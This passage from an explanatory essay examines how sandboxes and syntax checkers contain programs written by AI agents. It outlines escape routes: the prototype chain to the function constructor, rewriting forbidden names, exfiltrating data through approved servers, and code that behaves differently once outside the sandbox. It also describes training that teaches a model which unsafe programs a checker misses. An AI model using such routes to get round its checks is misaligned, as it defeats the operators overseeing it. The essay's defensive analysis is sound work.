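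An attacker doesn't draw programs in that way. Take a made-up checker with the gap that researchers found in n8n's filter, which overlooked property names written in backticks. Suppose that a collection of 100,000 harmful programs contains 100 that write a forbidden name like this, and that the checker rejects all the others. Its miss rate on the collection is 1 in 1,000. An author who knows about the gap will use backticks every time, and the checker will then miss every one of that author's programs. In general:

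> miss rate for an author = share of that author's harmful programs that use a hole

The checker is the same in both cases. Only the share has changed, from 0.1% to 100%.

Searching for a hole often means trying different ways to write the same operation. Pillar Security broke n8n's filter twice and, according to SecurityWeek, explained both breaks by saying "we found ways to express the same operations differently". Even a very large collection of ordinary programs can lack the one expression that exposes a hole. SandDriller's tests found no violation in SES, which had a serious escape in the same year.

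Such a search can also start from published cases. NVD's *CVE-2026-25533 Detail* describes Enclave, a JavaScript sandbox built for code from AI agents. Before version 2.10.1, guest code could get past its syntax-tree check with computed property names and could reach the function constructor through references to host objects. Enclave's protection of error objects also didn't account for the peculiarities of Node's `vm` module. All three problems had appeared in earlier sandboxes. Models have presumably seen many descriptions of such escapes in training.

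### A thousand tries

A small miss rate can still matter if the author may try often. Suppose that a checker misses 1 harmful program in 1,000 and that each try is independent of the others, like a throw of a die. The chance that it rejects all of *n* harmful programs is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

> chance of at least one miss = 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one miss |
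|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 350 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These are few tries for a program that runs unattended. In one security experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude about 350 chances at a single task.

The sum is only an illustration, because tries against a checker aren't independent. A throw of a die doesn't affect the next throw, but a checker normally gives the same program the same verdict every time, and a hole either exists or does not. Depending on how the tries are related, the same miss rate of 1 in 1,000 can lead to very different results:

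- **The author tries each option once.** Suppose there are 1,000 ways to write a forbidden operation and the checker overlooks exactly one. An author who picks one at random has a chance of 1 in 1,000. An author who goes through the whole list is certain to succeed by the thousandth try.
- **There may be no hole to find.** Suppose that 999 of 1,000 companies have a sound checker and one company's checker accepts everything. An author who doesn't know which company this is has a chance of 1 in 1,000 against any of them. After a thousand tries against the same company, the chance is still 1 in 1,000.

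So the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 tries can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Where it falls in that range depends mainly on whether the checker has a hole. FBJS, ADsafe, AngularJS, vm2 and n8n all had several, so it would be rash to assume that a filter on a large language has none.

Assuming independence also underestimates the number of misses after the first success. With independent tries, an author who submits 1,000 harmful programs can expect one miss. But if the author notices the first success and keeps using the same hole, a success at try 400 means that the remaining 600 programs will pass as well. Averaged over all outcomes, including the 37% of cases in which the search never succeeds, the author can expect about 368 misses. The number falls if the host's operator notices the first escape and repairs the checker, but the checker can't alert the operator, since it recorded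 that program as safe.

### Selection by the checker's verdict

When a program fails, agents commonly show the model the error message, and the model writes another version. This helps when a checker rejects a harmless program, as every checker for a rich language sometimes must. But if the agent repeats this until the checker accepts a version, the checker is selecting from a series of programs rather than checking just one.

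Suppose that a model sets out to write 10,000 programs, of which 100 would harm the host. The checker wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless programs and correctly rejects 99% of the harmful ones. The table compares an agent that gives up after one rejection with one that allows up to 100 tries, on the pessimistic assumption that every new version of a harmful program does the same harm and has a fresh 1% chance of passing:

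| | Harmless programs accepted | Harmful programs accepted | Harmful share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 9,405 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Up to 100 tries | 9,900 | 63 | 0.6% |

The checker is equally accurate in both rows, but a program that reaches the host is about 60 times as likely to be harmful in the second row as in the first.

The effect of a rejection depends on how the model responds. After being told that programs may not delete files, a model might return a list of files for the user to delete, which would remove the danger. Or it might look for another function that deletes files. It could do this without intending harm, just to complete the task. If the retry is accepted, a developer who looks only at the verdicts can't tell which of these happened. Keeping the rejected versions at least lets the developer compare them with the accepted one.

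Training can make the selection permanent. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and the training method makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends partly on whether the checker accepts the program, training favours programs that pass. Most of the time this should teach the model to avoid forbidden operations, as the developer wants. But a harmful program that passes because of a flaw in the checker and completes its task gets the same score as a safe one. If the model writes such programs during training, it will write more of them later.

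If training rewards a model for getting its programs accepted, the developer would see the acceptance rate rise towards 100% whether the model has learned to write safely or has learned which unsafe programs the checker misses. The developer couldn't tell which from the checker's verdicts, and would need another measurement, such as a record of what the programs do when run on an isolated machine.

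### What models found in 2026

The argument so far depends on a model being able to find holes that a checker's developers missed. In 2026, models found such holes in much more heavily tested software.

The overall number of known flaws rose steeply in 2026. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). These totals include flaws people found without AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of flaws researchers find.

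Microsoft's figures have a clearer link to AI. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) counts 1,413 flaws fixed in October, more than the 1,261 the company fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits large language models for the high volume of discoveries, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026).

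Models also found flaws in the software that runs programs, on which every sandbox depends. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) credits AI with finding both, and *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks the discovery among the most consequential that AI has made in security. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes only one of the two to AI-assisted work. OpenAI said that the firm Calif had identified it with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts quoted in the article stressed human judgement and guidance, so people and the model found the flaw together.

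Six days later, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. The company described five cases in which the model combined flaws into a working attack, with little or no action by the user.

The most informative comparison concerns the V8 engine. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs on it all the time. Fuzzilli is a *fuzzer*, which generates huge numbers of test programs and runs them to see whether the engine misbehaves. BigSleep uses a language model, which reads each day's changes to V8 and writes a test program for every bug it discovers. These are their results from April to September 2026:

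| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without marked duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Groß considers the last row the fairest, because many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates. The two sets of reports overlapped on only 25% of specific bugs. Since this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, Groß also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which put it at roughly 60%. On either figure, a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the two bug-finding methods. A checker that has passed a large automated test may therefore still have flaws that a model could find by reading its source code.

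This evidence applies only partly to syntax checkers, because V8 is an enormous program that changes daily, while a checker can be small enough for one person to read. Flaws in V8 also weaken isolates, the main alternative to a syntax check, because isolates rely on the engine to keep guest code and host apart.

At least one JavaScript sandbox vulnerability discovered in 2026 is explicitly credited to AI-assisted research. Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere, ran programs in Pyodide and gave them a stand-in for the browser's `document` object. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that the stand-in was an ordinary JavaScript object and so inherited from `Object.prototype`. A sandboxed program could follow the prototype chain to the function constructor, reach Node's own functions, and run commands with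 full administrator rights inside the container. CERT credits the discovery to Jeremy Brown, who used "AI-assisted vulnerability research". Cohere released a final, repaired version and retired the project.

The case shows that AI-assisted research now includes this kind of software, but not how much the model contributed. ADsafe had already blocked the route through `constructor`, so finding it required no new idea. The credits in the reports on the year's vm2 and n8n flaws list people and companies, not the tools they used.

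Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. A researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, said AI had so far helped more with discovery than with exploitation. Even so, Greig reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers thought attackers might find it easier to use AI on published patches than to look for unknown flaws. Each published patch to a checker therefore describes a flaw that attackers can still exploit on hosts running an older version.

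### What favours restriction

The differences so far make the checker's job harder, but in some ways a model is much easier to work with than the web developers of 2008. Those developers had existing programs, habits and deadlines, and they might move to another website if a sandbox inconvenienced them. Much of the old safe subsets' complexity came from trying to accommodate them.

Caja needed its larger dialect, Valija, to run libraries like Prototype, and Jt's ban on `a[n]` would have annoyed programmers used to writing it. A model that writes a new program for each task has no old code to support. If the host's instructions call for `a.slice(n, n + 1).pop()` instead of `a[n]`, the model can write that every time without inconveniencing a programmer. It could also write Blancura's long prefixes, for which the researchers had to build a compiler.

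The host could go further and ask for programs in a tiny language with no objects, no prototypes and no way to look up a name computed by the program. Most escapes from JavaScript sandboxes depend on these features, so they would no longer work. The host's developers could also leave the language unchanged for years. RestrictedPython's developers have to keep up with each new version of Python because their users expect to write it, but a model needs new syntax only if the host asks for it.

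Rejections are also less of a burden when a model writes the code. Suppose a strict checker refuses 30% of harmless programs. If each new version has the same chance of passing, the model needs 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, tries on average, which may take a few seconds and a little computing power. Few advertisers would have accepted a sandbox that rejected almost a third of their harmless code. The estimate is too optimistic for tasks that need something the language lacks, since rewriting won't help with those. But when a model can quickly rewrite rejected code, there is much less pressure to make the checker more permissive. That pressure was one reason the old designers accepted languages they couldn't fully analyse.

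The company that runs an agent can often choose the model's instructions, the language, the checker and the functions that programs may call. Its position is like that of Facebook, which controlled both the sandbox and the surrounding page, whereas ADsafe's designers had no control over the pages where advertisements would run. The company may also have far fewer functions to examine than Facebook did.

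Operators can use capable models to examine a checker before an attacker does. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes how Figma tested its model reviewers on 66 real vulnerabilities that human reviewers and conventional scanning tools had missed. Together, two models caught 50 of them (75.8%). Figma runs both because they catch different bugs. This is impressive as a second line of review, but an attacker may need only one of the 16 vulnerabilities that both models missed.

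These advantages make restriction more attractive, but they don't fix a weak checker. If the checker is sound, the model can rewrite a rejected program a thousand times and whatever passes will still be safe. But if the checker is a denylist over most of JavaScript or Python, those attempts become a search for a name or notation that the list omits. An operator who wants the benefit of easy retries therefore has a reason to choose a language small enough for someone to establish that its checker is sound.

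That choice has a drawback, because models are trained on far more ordinary Python than code in a language that one company invented. The instructions have to explain the new language, and the model may make more mistakes in it. A small language also can't do much until the host adds functions for reading files, searching the web or editing images. Each function gives programs another power, and the checker can't determine whether a permitted call serves the user or an attacker.

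## Which restrictions on programs have held up better, and what do they leave open?

ADsafe and FBJS restricted JavaScript, which was already in wide use and had not been designed for checking. WebAssembly's designers developed the language and its checker together, so that an accepted program could affect only its own memory and whatever the host gave it. WebAssembly has had sandbox escapes too, but mostly because engines implemented the language incorrectly, whereas FBJS guest programs often escaped by using JavaScript exactly as its standard described.

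### How WebAssembly checks a program

A WebAssembly program, or *module*, consists of functions built from simple instructions. Most instructions take values from the top of a stack and put their result back on it. Before a module runs, the checker reads each function once from beginning to end and keeps a stack of types in place of the values. Here is what it does with a function that adds 20 and 22:

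| Instruction | What the checker does | Stack of types afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 20` | Adds the type of a 32-bit integer | i32 |
| `i32.const 22` | Adds another | i32, i32 |
| `i32.add` | Removes two i32s and adds one for the result | i32 |

If the second line were `f64.const 2.5`, the checker would reject the module because `i32.add` needs a 32-bit integer, not a 64-bit floating-point number. The checker also tracks the blocks and loops around the current instruction. A jump may lead only to one of these, and the types on the stack must match the types required there. One pass is therefore enough, even for a program with many loops.

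WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm* calls the procedure sound and complete because it accepts exactly the modules that follow the typing rules. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, since whether a module follows the rules depends only on its text. The procedure doesn't determine whether a module is harmless.

JavaScript's checkers had the most trouble with `obj[key]`. WebAssembly modules also compute where to read and write while they run, but the result is only a position in a row of bytes that the host has set aside. If the position is past the end, the engine stops the program. Like FBJS's `idx`, this check happens at run time, but it needs only the size of the memory, not a list of dangerous names, and the module can't replace it or run code in the middle of it.

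There is also no prototype chain to follow from a number to the host's `Function`. According to W3C (2025), which publishes the standard, a module has "no ambient access" to its surroundings. To use anything outside itself, it has to declare an import:

```
(import "host" "ticket_price" (func (param i32) (result i32)))
```

This line requests a host function that takes one integer and returns another. The host can read all such requests before it runs anything, and refuse any of them. If the host passes in one of its own objects, the module gets an opaque reference, which it can pass back to a host function but can't look inside.

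### The proof and the compilers

These rules make it possible to prove the kind of theorem that researchers had struggled to prove for JavaScript. Under WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* theorem, a valid program never reads or writes any memory except what it has defined, such as its variables and its row of bytes. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, Watt proved the type system sound using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Researchers had written the proofs about Jt and Js by hand, for a standard written in prose, whereas WebAssembly's standard included formal rules from early on.

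Adding features to a language still creates work for the people who maintain its soundness proof. WebAssembly's *SpecTec has been adopted* (2025) explains that contributors of new features had to write every rule twice, once in prose and once in formal notation, and that the proof's maintainers then had to translate the rules again. With SpecTec, contributors write each rule once and a tool generates both the prose and the formal notation.

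The theorem is about the language, but a browser or server runs machine code that a compiler produces from the module. A compiler bug can let a valid module escape. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) covers 12 flaws in Wasmtime, an engine that runs WebAssembly outside browsers. Its developers found 11 of them in a three-week search with language models. The project published only a third as many advisories in all of 2025. Two of the 12 flaws were critical, which doubled the total number of critical flaws in the project's history.

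One of the critical flaws was in how Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, generated code for ARM64 processors. Researchers had formally verified the rules by which Cranelift translates instructions, but nobody had updated their formal model after the developers changed the rules in version 32. Once someone updated it, the verification flagged the same bug that the language models had found. Three lesser flaws concerned text passed between modules. The developers had written tests for both valid and invalid text, but their fuzzer tried only valid text. A fuzzer that also tried invalid text could conceivably have found all three.

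In October, Wasmtime's maintainers fixed two more critical flaws in Cranelift, each rated 9.9 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) notes that one of them still affected ARM64 machines with the April patches installed. The maintainers have not reported any attacks.

Browsers have had such flaws too. NVD's *CVE-2026-3542 Detail* records that a malicious web page could make Chrome's WebAssembly component access memory outside the permitted bounds. Positive Technologies' *Google · Google Chrome · CVE-2026-3542* locates the flaw in the code for asm.js, an older subset of JavaScript designed for speed.

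Validation also doesn't protect the data inside a module. Many modules are compiled from C, and *WADE* (2026) points out that they keep C's memory errors. Suppose a module reads customers' emails and may call a host function that sends email. A malformed message could overwrite the module's data and make it call that function with an attacker's text. The module would still access only its own memory and call only a function the host had allowed.

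### Native Client and the eBPF verifier

Google had earlier tried to check ordinary machine code. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) presented a sandbox that let web pages run programs for x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, at close to full speed. x86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading, just as "scold" read from its second letter becomes "cold". A program could therefore pass a check of one sequence of instructions, then run a different sequence by jumping into the middle of an instruction.

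Native Client ruled this out by restricting the program's layout. Compilers had to arrange the program in 32-byte blocks, with no instruction crossing a block boundary, and round every computed jump to the start of a block. The checker rejected any program that broke these rules, so it read the same instructions that the processor would run, even if the compiler was untrustworthy.

The computer scientist Greg Morrisett put the loss of speed at only about 5% (The Register, 2011). He was particularly worried about security holes in the checker. Google's 2009 contest had turned up some bugs, but by 2011 he considered the system "pretty robust". WebAssembly has since replaced it.

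The Linux *kernel*, the core of the operating system, has a more ambitious checker. Users can add small programs, called eBPF programs, to a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Since an error there could compromise the whole machine, the eBPF verifier follows every path through a program and works out each variable's possible values. It must establish that the program uses memory safely and always finishes.

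Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. In simplified form, it writes two records one after the other into a space of 800 bytes:

```
used = write_record(space, 800);            // writes at most 800 bytes
if (used < 0) return 0;                     // a negative number means an error
write_record(space + used, 800 - used);     // fills at most what is left
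```

If the first record takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and has 500 bytes left, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. The same limit holds for any other length of the first record. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately, so it loses the fact that a later start leaves less room. It calculates that the record starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, so it could end at byte 1,600.

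Such refusals slow programmers down, but approving an unsafe program is dangerous. If the verifier calculates that a number is at most 100 when it can be 5,000, it may approve a program that writes far outside its space. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found such bugs in the verifier's range analysis and used formal methods to correct them. Part of that analysis treats each binary digit as 0, 1 or unknown, so "10?" stands for either 4 or 5. Researchers have proved that the verifier's rules for adding and subtracting such numbers are correct, but the verifier is a large program and these rules are only one part of it.

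The verifier can also accept a harmful program while working as intended. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bugs that the verifier accepts. One real program copied file names out of the kernel, along with about 4,000 bytes of neighbouring kernel memory per name. The verifier had established that the copy fitted into its destination, but it could not determine where the name ended. Using the model Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found nine such bugs in existing programs, and developers have acknowledged and fixed eight.

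Most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs, so the verifier is seldom the only protection against a stranger.

These programs also offer a test of whether a model can easily rewrite what a strict checker rejects. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gave a model 75 rejected programs and one attempt to repair each. The model repaired 22. It repaired 38 when a tool showed it where each program had lost the information that the verifier needed. Rewriting isn't so easy when an error message points to the wrong place, and about half of the programs still failed with the better message.

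### Programs that arrive with a proof

A programmer whose program the kernel rejects could instead supply a proof that it is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this approach, called *proof-carrying code*, in the 1990s. The proof must show that the program obeys the host's rules, and the host runs a small program to check it. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones.

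Two recent projects have added this to eBPF. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, it writes down a formula for the case in which the program reaches that point and the safety condition fails. A separate program outside the kernel then tries to prove that this case is impossible. For the two records, with *s* for the length of the first, the argument runs like this:

1. The program has reached the second call, so *s* is between 0 and 800.
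2. Suppose that the second record ends beyond the space, so *s* + (800 − *s*) > 800.
3. By ordinary algebra, *s* + (800 − *s*) = 800.
4. It follows that 800 > 800, which is false, so the second record can't end beyond the space.

The actual proof has 33 steps, 20 of which only show that converting *s* between number sizes leaves it unchanged. According to Cai and colleagues, the two projects let the kernel load thousands of safe programs that it had previously refused.

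Users still have to trust the checker, though not the author or the program that found the proof. In one of the projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework, the checker was about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues tried to formalise it and found 13 bugs. Some of its rules of algebra were wrong, and for some kinds of step it accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. Even the proof about the two records contained such a step. An attacker could have used a forged proof to get an unsafe program into the kernel.

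Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the dangerous case is impossible. Its time and memory use also have a proven limit, so nobody can tie up the kernel with an enormous certificate. It is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. The proof still assumes that the eBPF verifier produces the right formula and that the C compiler is correct.

Few programs come with proofs, mainly because proofs have always been laborious to write. Language models are making them easier to write. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote a proof that one stage of the existing compiler CertiCoq is correct. The researchers gave general guidance and reviewed the result, but rarely had to explain the reasoning. *Heimdall* comes closer to having a model produce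 the program and the evidence together, since it uses a model to translate old eBPF programs into Rust and formally verifies the translation.

A model that writes programs for a host that doesn't trust it could do the same. The model wouldn't need to be honest, because a sound checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. But the host has to decide what the proof must show. If the model also chooses the theorem, it can supply a valid proof that its program always returns a number, even if the program also deletes files. In the eBPF systems, the kernel itself formulates the condition to be proved.

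### Small languages and CaMeL

A host that only needs short rules or calculations can avoid most of this machinery by offering a language with very little in it. Google created two such languages that are now in wide use. *Starlark* looks like Python and describes how to build software. *CEL*, the Common Expression Language, is for single expressions, such as a rule that decides whether to accept a request:

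```
order.total < 500 && order.country in ["FR", "NO"]
```

A CEL expression can't change anything or define a function, and it can use only the variables and functions that the host has declared. Starlark has functions and loops, but in its standard form it has no `while` loop and no recursion, so every program finishes eventually. Neither language can open a file unless the host adds a function for that.

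Starlark even includes `getattr`, which looks up an attribute by name and which n8n's filter for Python had to block. The function is dangerous in Python because an ordinary string has attributes that lead to the interpreter's internals. Starlark's designers never added such attributes, so they didn't have to find them. A Starlark string has only harmless methods such as `upper`, so it doesn't matter how a program computes the name it passes to `getattr`.

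*CaMeL*, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies a restricted language to prompt injection. It uses two models. One sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other reads emails and web pages but can't call any tools. Suppose that a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the address in Anna's latest message. The plan might look like this:

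```
message = latest_email("Anna")
address = ask_reader("Which address does she give?", message)
send_email(address, my_invoice())
```

The first model writes these lines before either model has read the message, so instructions hidden in the message can't change the plan. Those instructions may still mislead the second model, which `ask_reader` calls, but the worst it can do is return a wrong address.

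To deal with wrong addresses, CaMeL's interpreter attaches a record to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the record lists the value's sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the arguments and their records and returns "allow" or "deny". If only the user and Anna may read the invoice, a policy can block sending it to anyone else. Syntax checks and ordinary sandboxes can't do this because they don't track where text came from.

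*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks in which agents meet planted instructions, and completed the tasks about as well as before. Whether it would stop other attacks depends more on its policies and interpreter than on this score. CaMeL also can't check whether the data are true. If Anna's message gives the wrong price for a ticket, the plan will use that price, and the records won't show a problem.

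*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of Python because even a restricted form keeps features, such as reflection and exceptions, that make programs hard to analyse. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops. Changing the language would matter less for CaMeL than for smolagents, because planted text never reaches the model that writes CaMeL's programs. But if that model had unwanted aims of its own, Python's reflection would help it get around the restrictions, as `constructor` helped untrusted code in JavaScript sandboxes.

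*CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. CaMeL's own policies run at each tool call, so a plan can fail halfway, perhaps after cancelling an old booking but before making the new one.

### Barriers that ignore the program's text

Figma and n8n moved guests into a separate engine, where an author gains nothing by finding another notation for `constructor`. The main barriers of this kind differ in how much the guest still shares with the host:

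| Barrier | What the guest still shares | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | The process and the JavaScript engine | Copying data in and out |
| Separate process | The operating system's kernel | More memory, a slower start, and messages that pass through the kernel |
| Small virtual machine | The processor, and the host software that runs the virtual machine | Starting a second kernel and keeping it in memory |

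Isolates need few resources because one process can hold many of them, but their separate heaps do not protect the host if a flaw in the engine lets a guest write anywhere in the process's memory. Google has therefore added another barrier inside V8. According to *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025), V8 places most objects that JavaScript can reach in a reserved region of memory and keeps security-sensitive objects outside it. A guest that corrupts memory should then be able to damage only that region.

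The Spectre attacks, which researchers made public in January 2018, showed that a guest might not need any flaw in the engine. They exploit the way modern processors save time. Take a line that reads a price only if the index is within bounds:

```
if (i < 100) { x = prices[i]; }
```

If the processor has to wait for a value that the test needs, it predicts the outcome from what happened before and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but it may already have read past the end of the array. That read leaves traces in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can sometimes work out what the processor read by timing later operations.

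Under the rules of the language, this program never reads beyond the array, and a proof of this is still correct because it covers values, not timing. But the secret leaks through timing. Spectre therefore weakened every barrier that relied on a language or an engine to keep programs apart within one process, including isolates and safe subsets. Browser makers responded by making their clocks less precise and moving different websites into different processes, which the processor helps to separate. Some variants of the attack can also cross processes and virtual machines.

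WebAssembly's standard leaves the problem to whoever runs the modules. Wasmtime inserts protective instructions by default. According to Julia's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory on April's ARM64 flaw, these instructions also protected hosts from that flaw when switched on.

Virtual machines are the strongest of these barriers, but they also rely on a lot of host software. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes a break of Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found that a guest could send network packets that each carried back about 32 bytes of the host's memory. He also used the flaw to take control of the host on his own test machines. The fault was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, which handled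 the guest's packets, rather than in the virtual machine. Yibelo's main tool for the analysis was the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The flaw was serious and affected a component that cloud providers share. But Yibelo needed an error in the kernel to escape, whereas others broke n8n's filter with only a pair of backticks and an arrow function.

### What an accepted program may still do

A perfect checker inside a perfect virtual machine would still run any program that does harm with the powers the host has granted. Suppose that a company asks an agent to email every customer a statement of account, and gives its programs three functions. `customers` returns the list of customers, `statement` produces one customer's statement, and `send_email` sends a text to an address. The model should write this:

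```
for c in customers():
    send_email(c.address, statement(c))
```

Because of an error or a planted instruction, it writes this instead:

```
people = customers()
for c in people:
    send_email(people[0].address, statement(c))
```

If the company has 2,000 customers, the first one on the list now receives 2,000 statements, of which 1,999 belong to other people. The program contains no forbidden name and uses no reflection. It would be just as harmful in Starlark or WebAssembly, and a virtual machine with access to the same three functions would not stop it. A proof that the program is memory-safe would be correct but would not rule out this harm.

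The company can prevent this harm by giving programs less access, which is the idea behind Caja's `countVisit`. If it replaces `statement` and `send_email` with a single function, `send_statement(c)`, which looks up the address itself, no program can send a statement to the wrong customer, though one could still call the function a hundred times for every customer. CaMeL could also stop the program if somebody had recorded that only the customer may read each statement. Both approaches require a person to work out what the task requires, and the answer will be different for the next task.

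Data can also leave through channels that the host has approved, such as email, and limiting the destinations doesn't always prevent this. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers at the company AIR got data out of Vercel Sandbox even though its network filter allowed only approved servers. The sandbox sent the data to an approved server, which passed it on to the attacker's server. Even a program that may answer only yes or no can reveal a 128-bit secret key in 128 answers.

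A program in a restricted language can still use too much time or memory. Starlark guarantees that a program finishes, but three nested loops over a list of 10,000 items take a trillion steps, which is more than a day at ten million steps a second. Hosts therefore need limits on time and memory whatever language they choose, and those limits have to cover work that the host does for the guest. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) is about attacks on resource isolation.

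A program can run harmlessly and still produce a dangerous result. The flaw in smolagents' remote executor arose this way, when the host loaded a file that could contain code. People can also create this risk by hand. A guest may return a script, a spreadsheet with formulas or a change to the company's own software, and someone may then run it on an ordinary computer with all their permissions. The sandbox's limits applied while the guest was producing the file, but they don't apply when the file is run elsewhere. A clean test run in the sandbox isn't much of a guarantee either, because a program can check where it is running and behave differently elsewhere, much as `fickle` changed its answer after the check.
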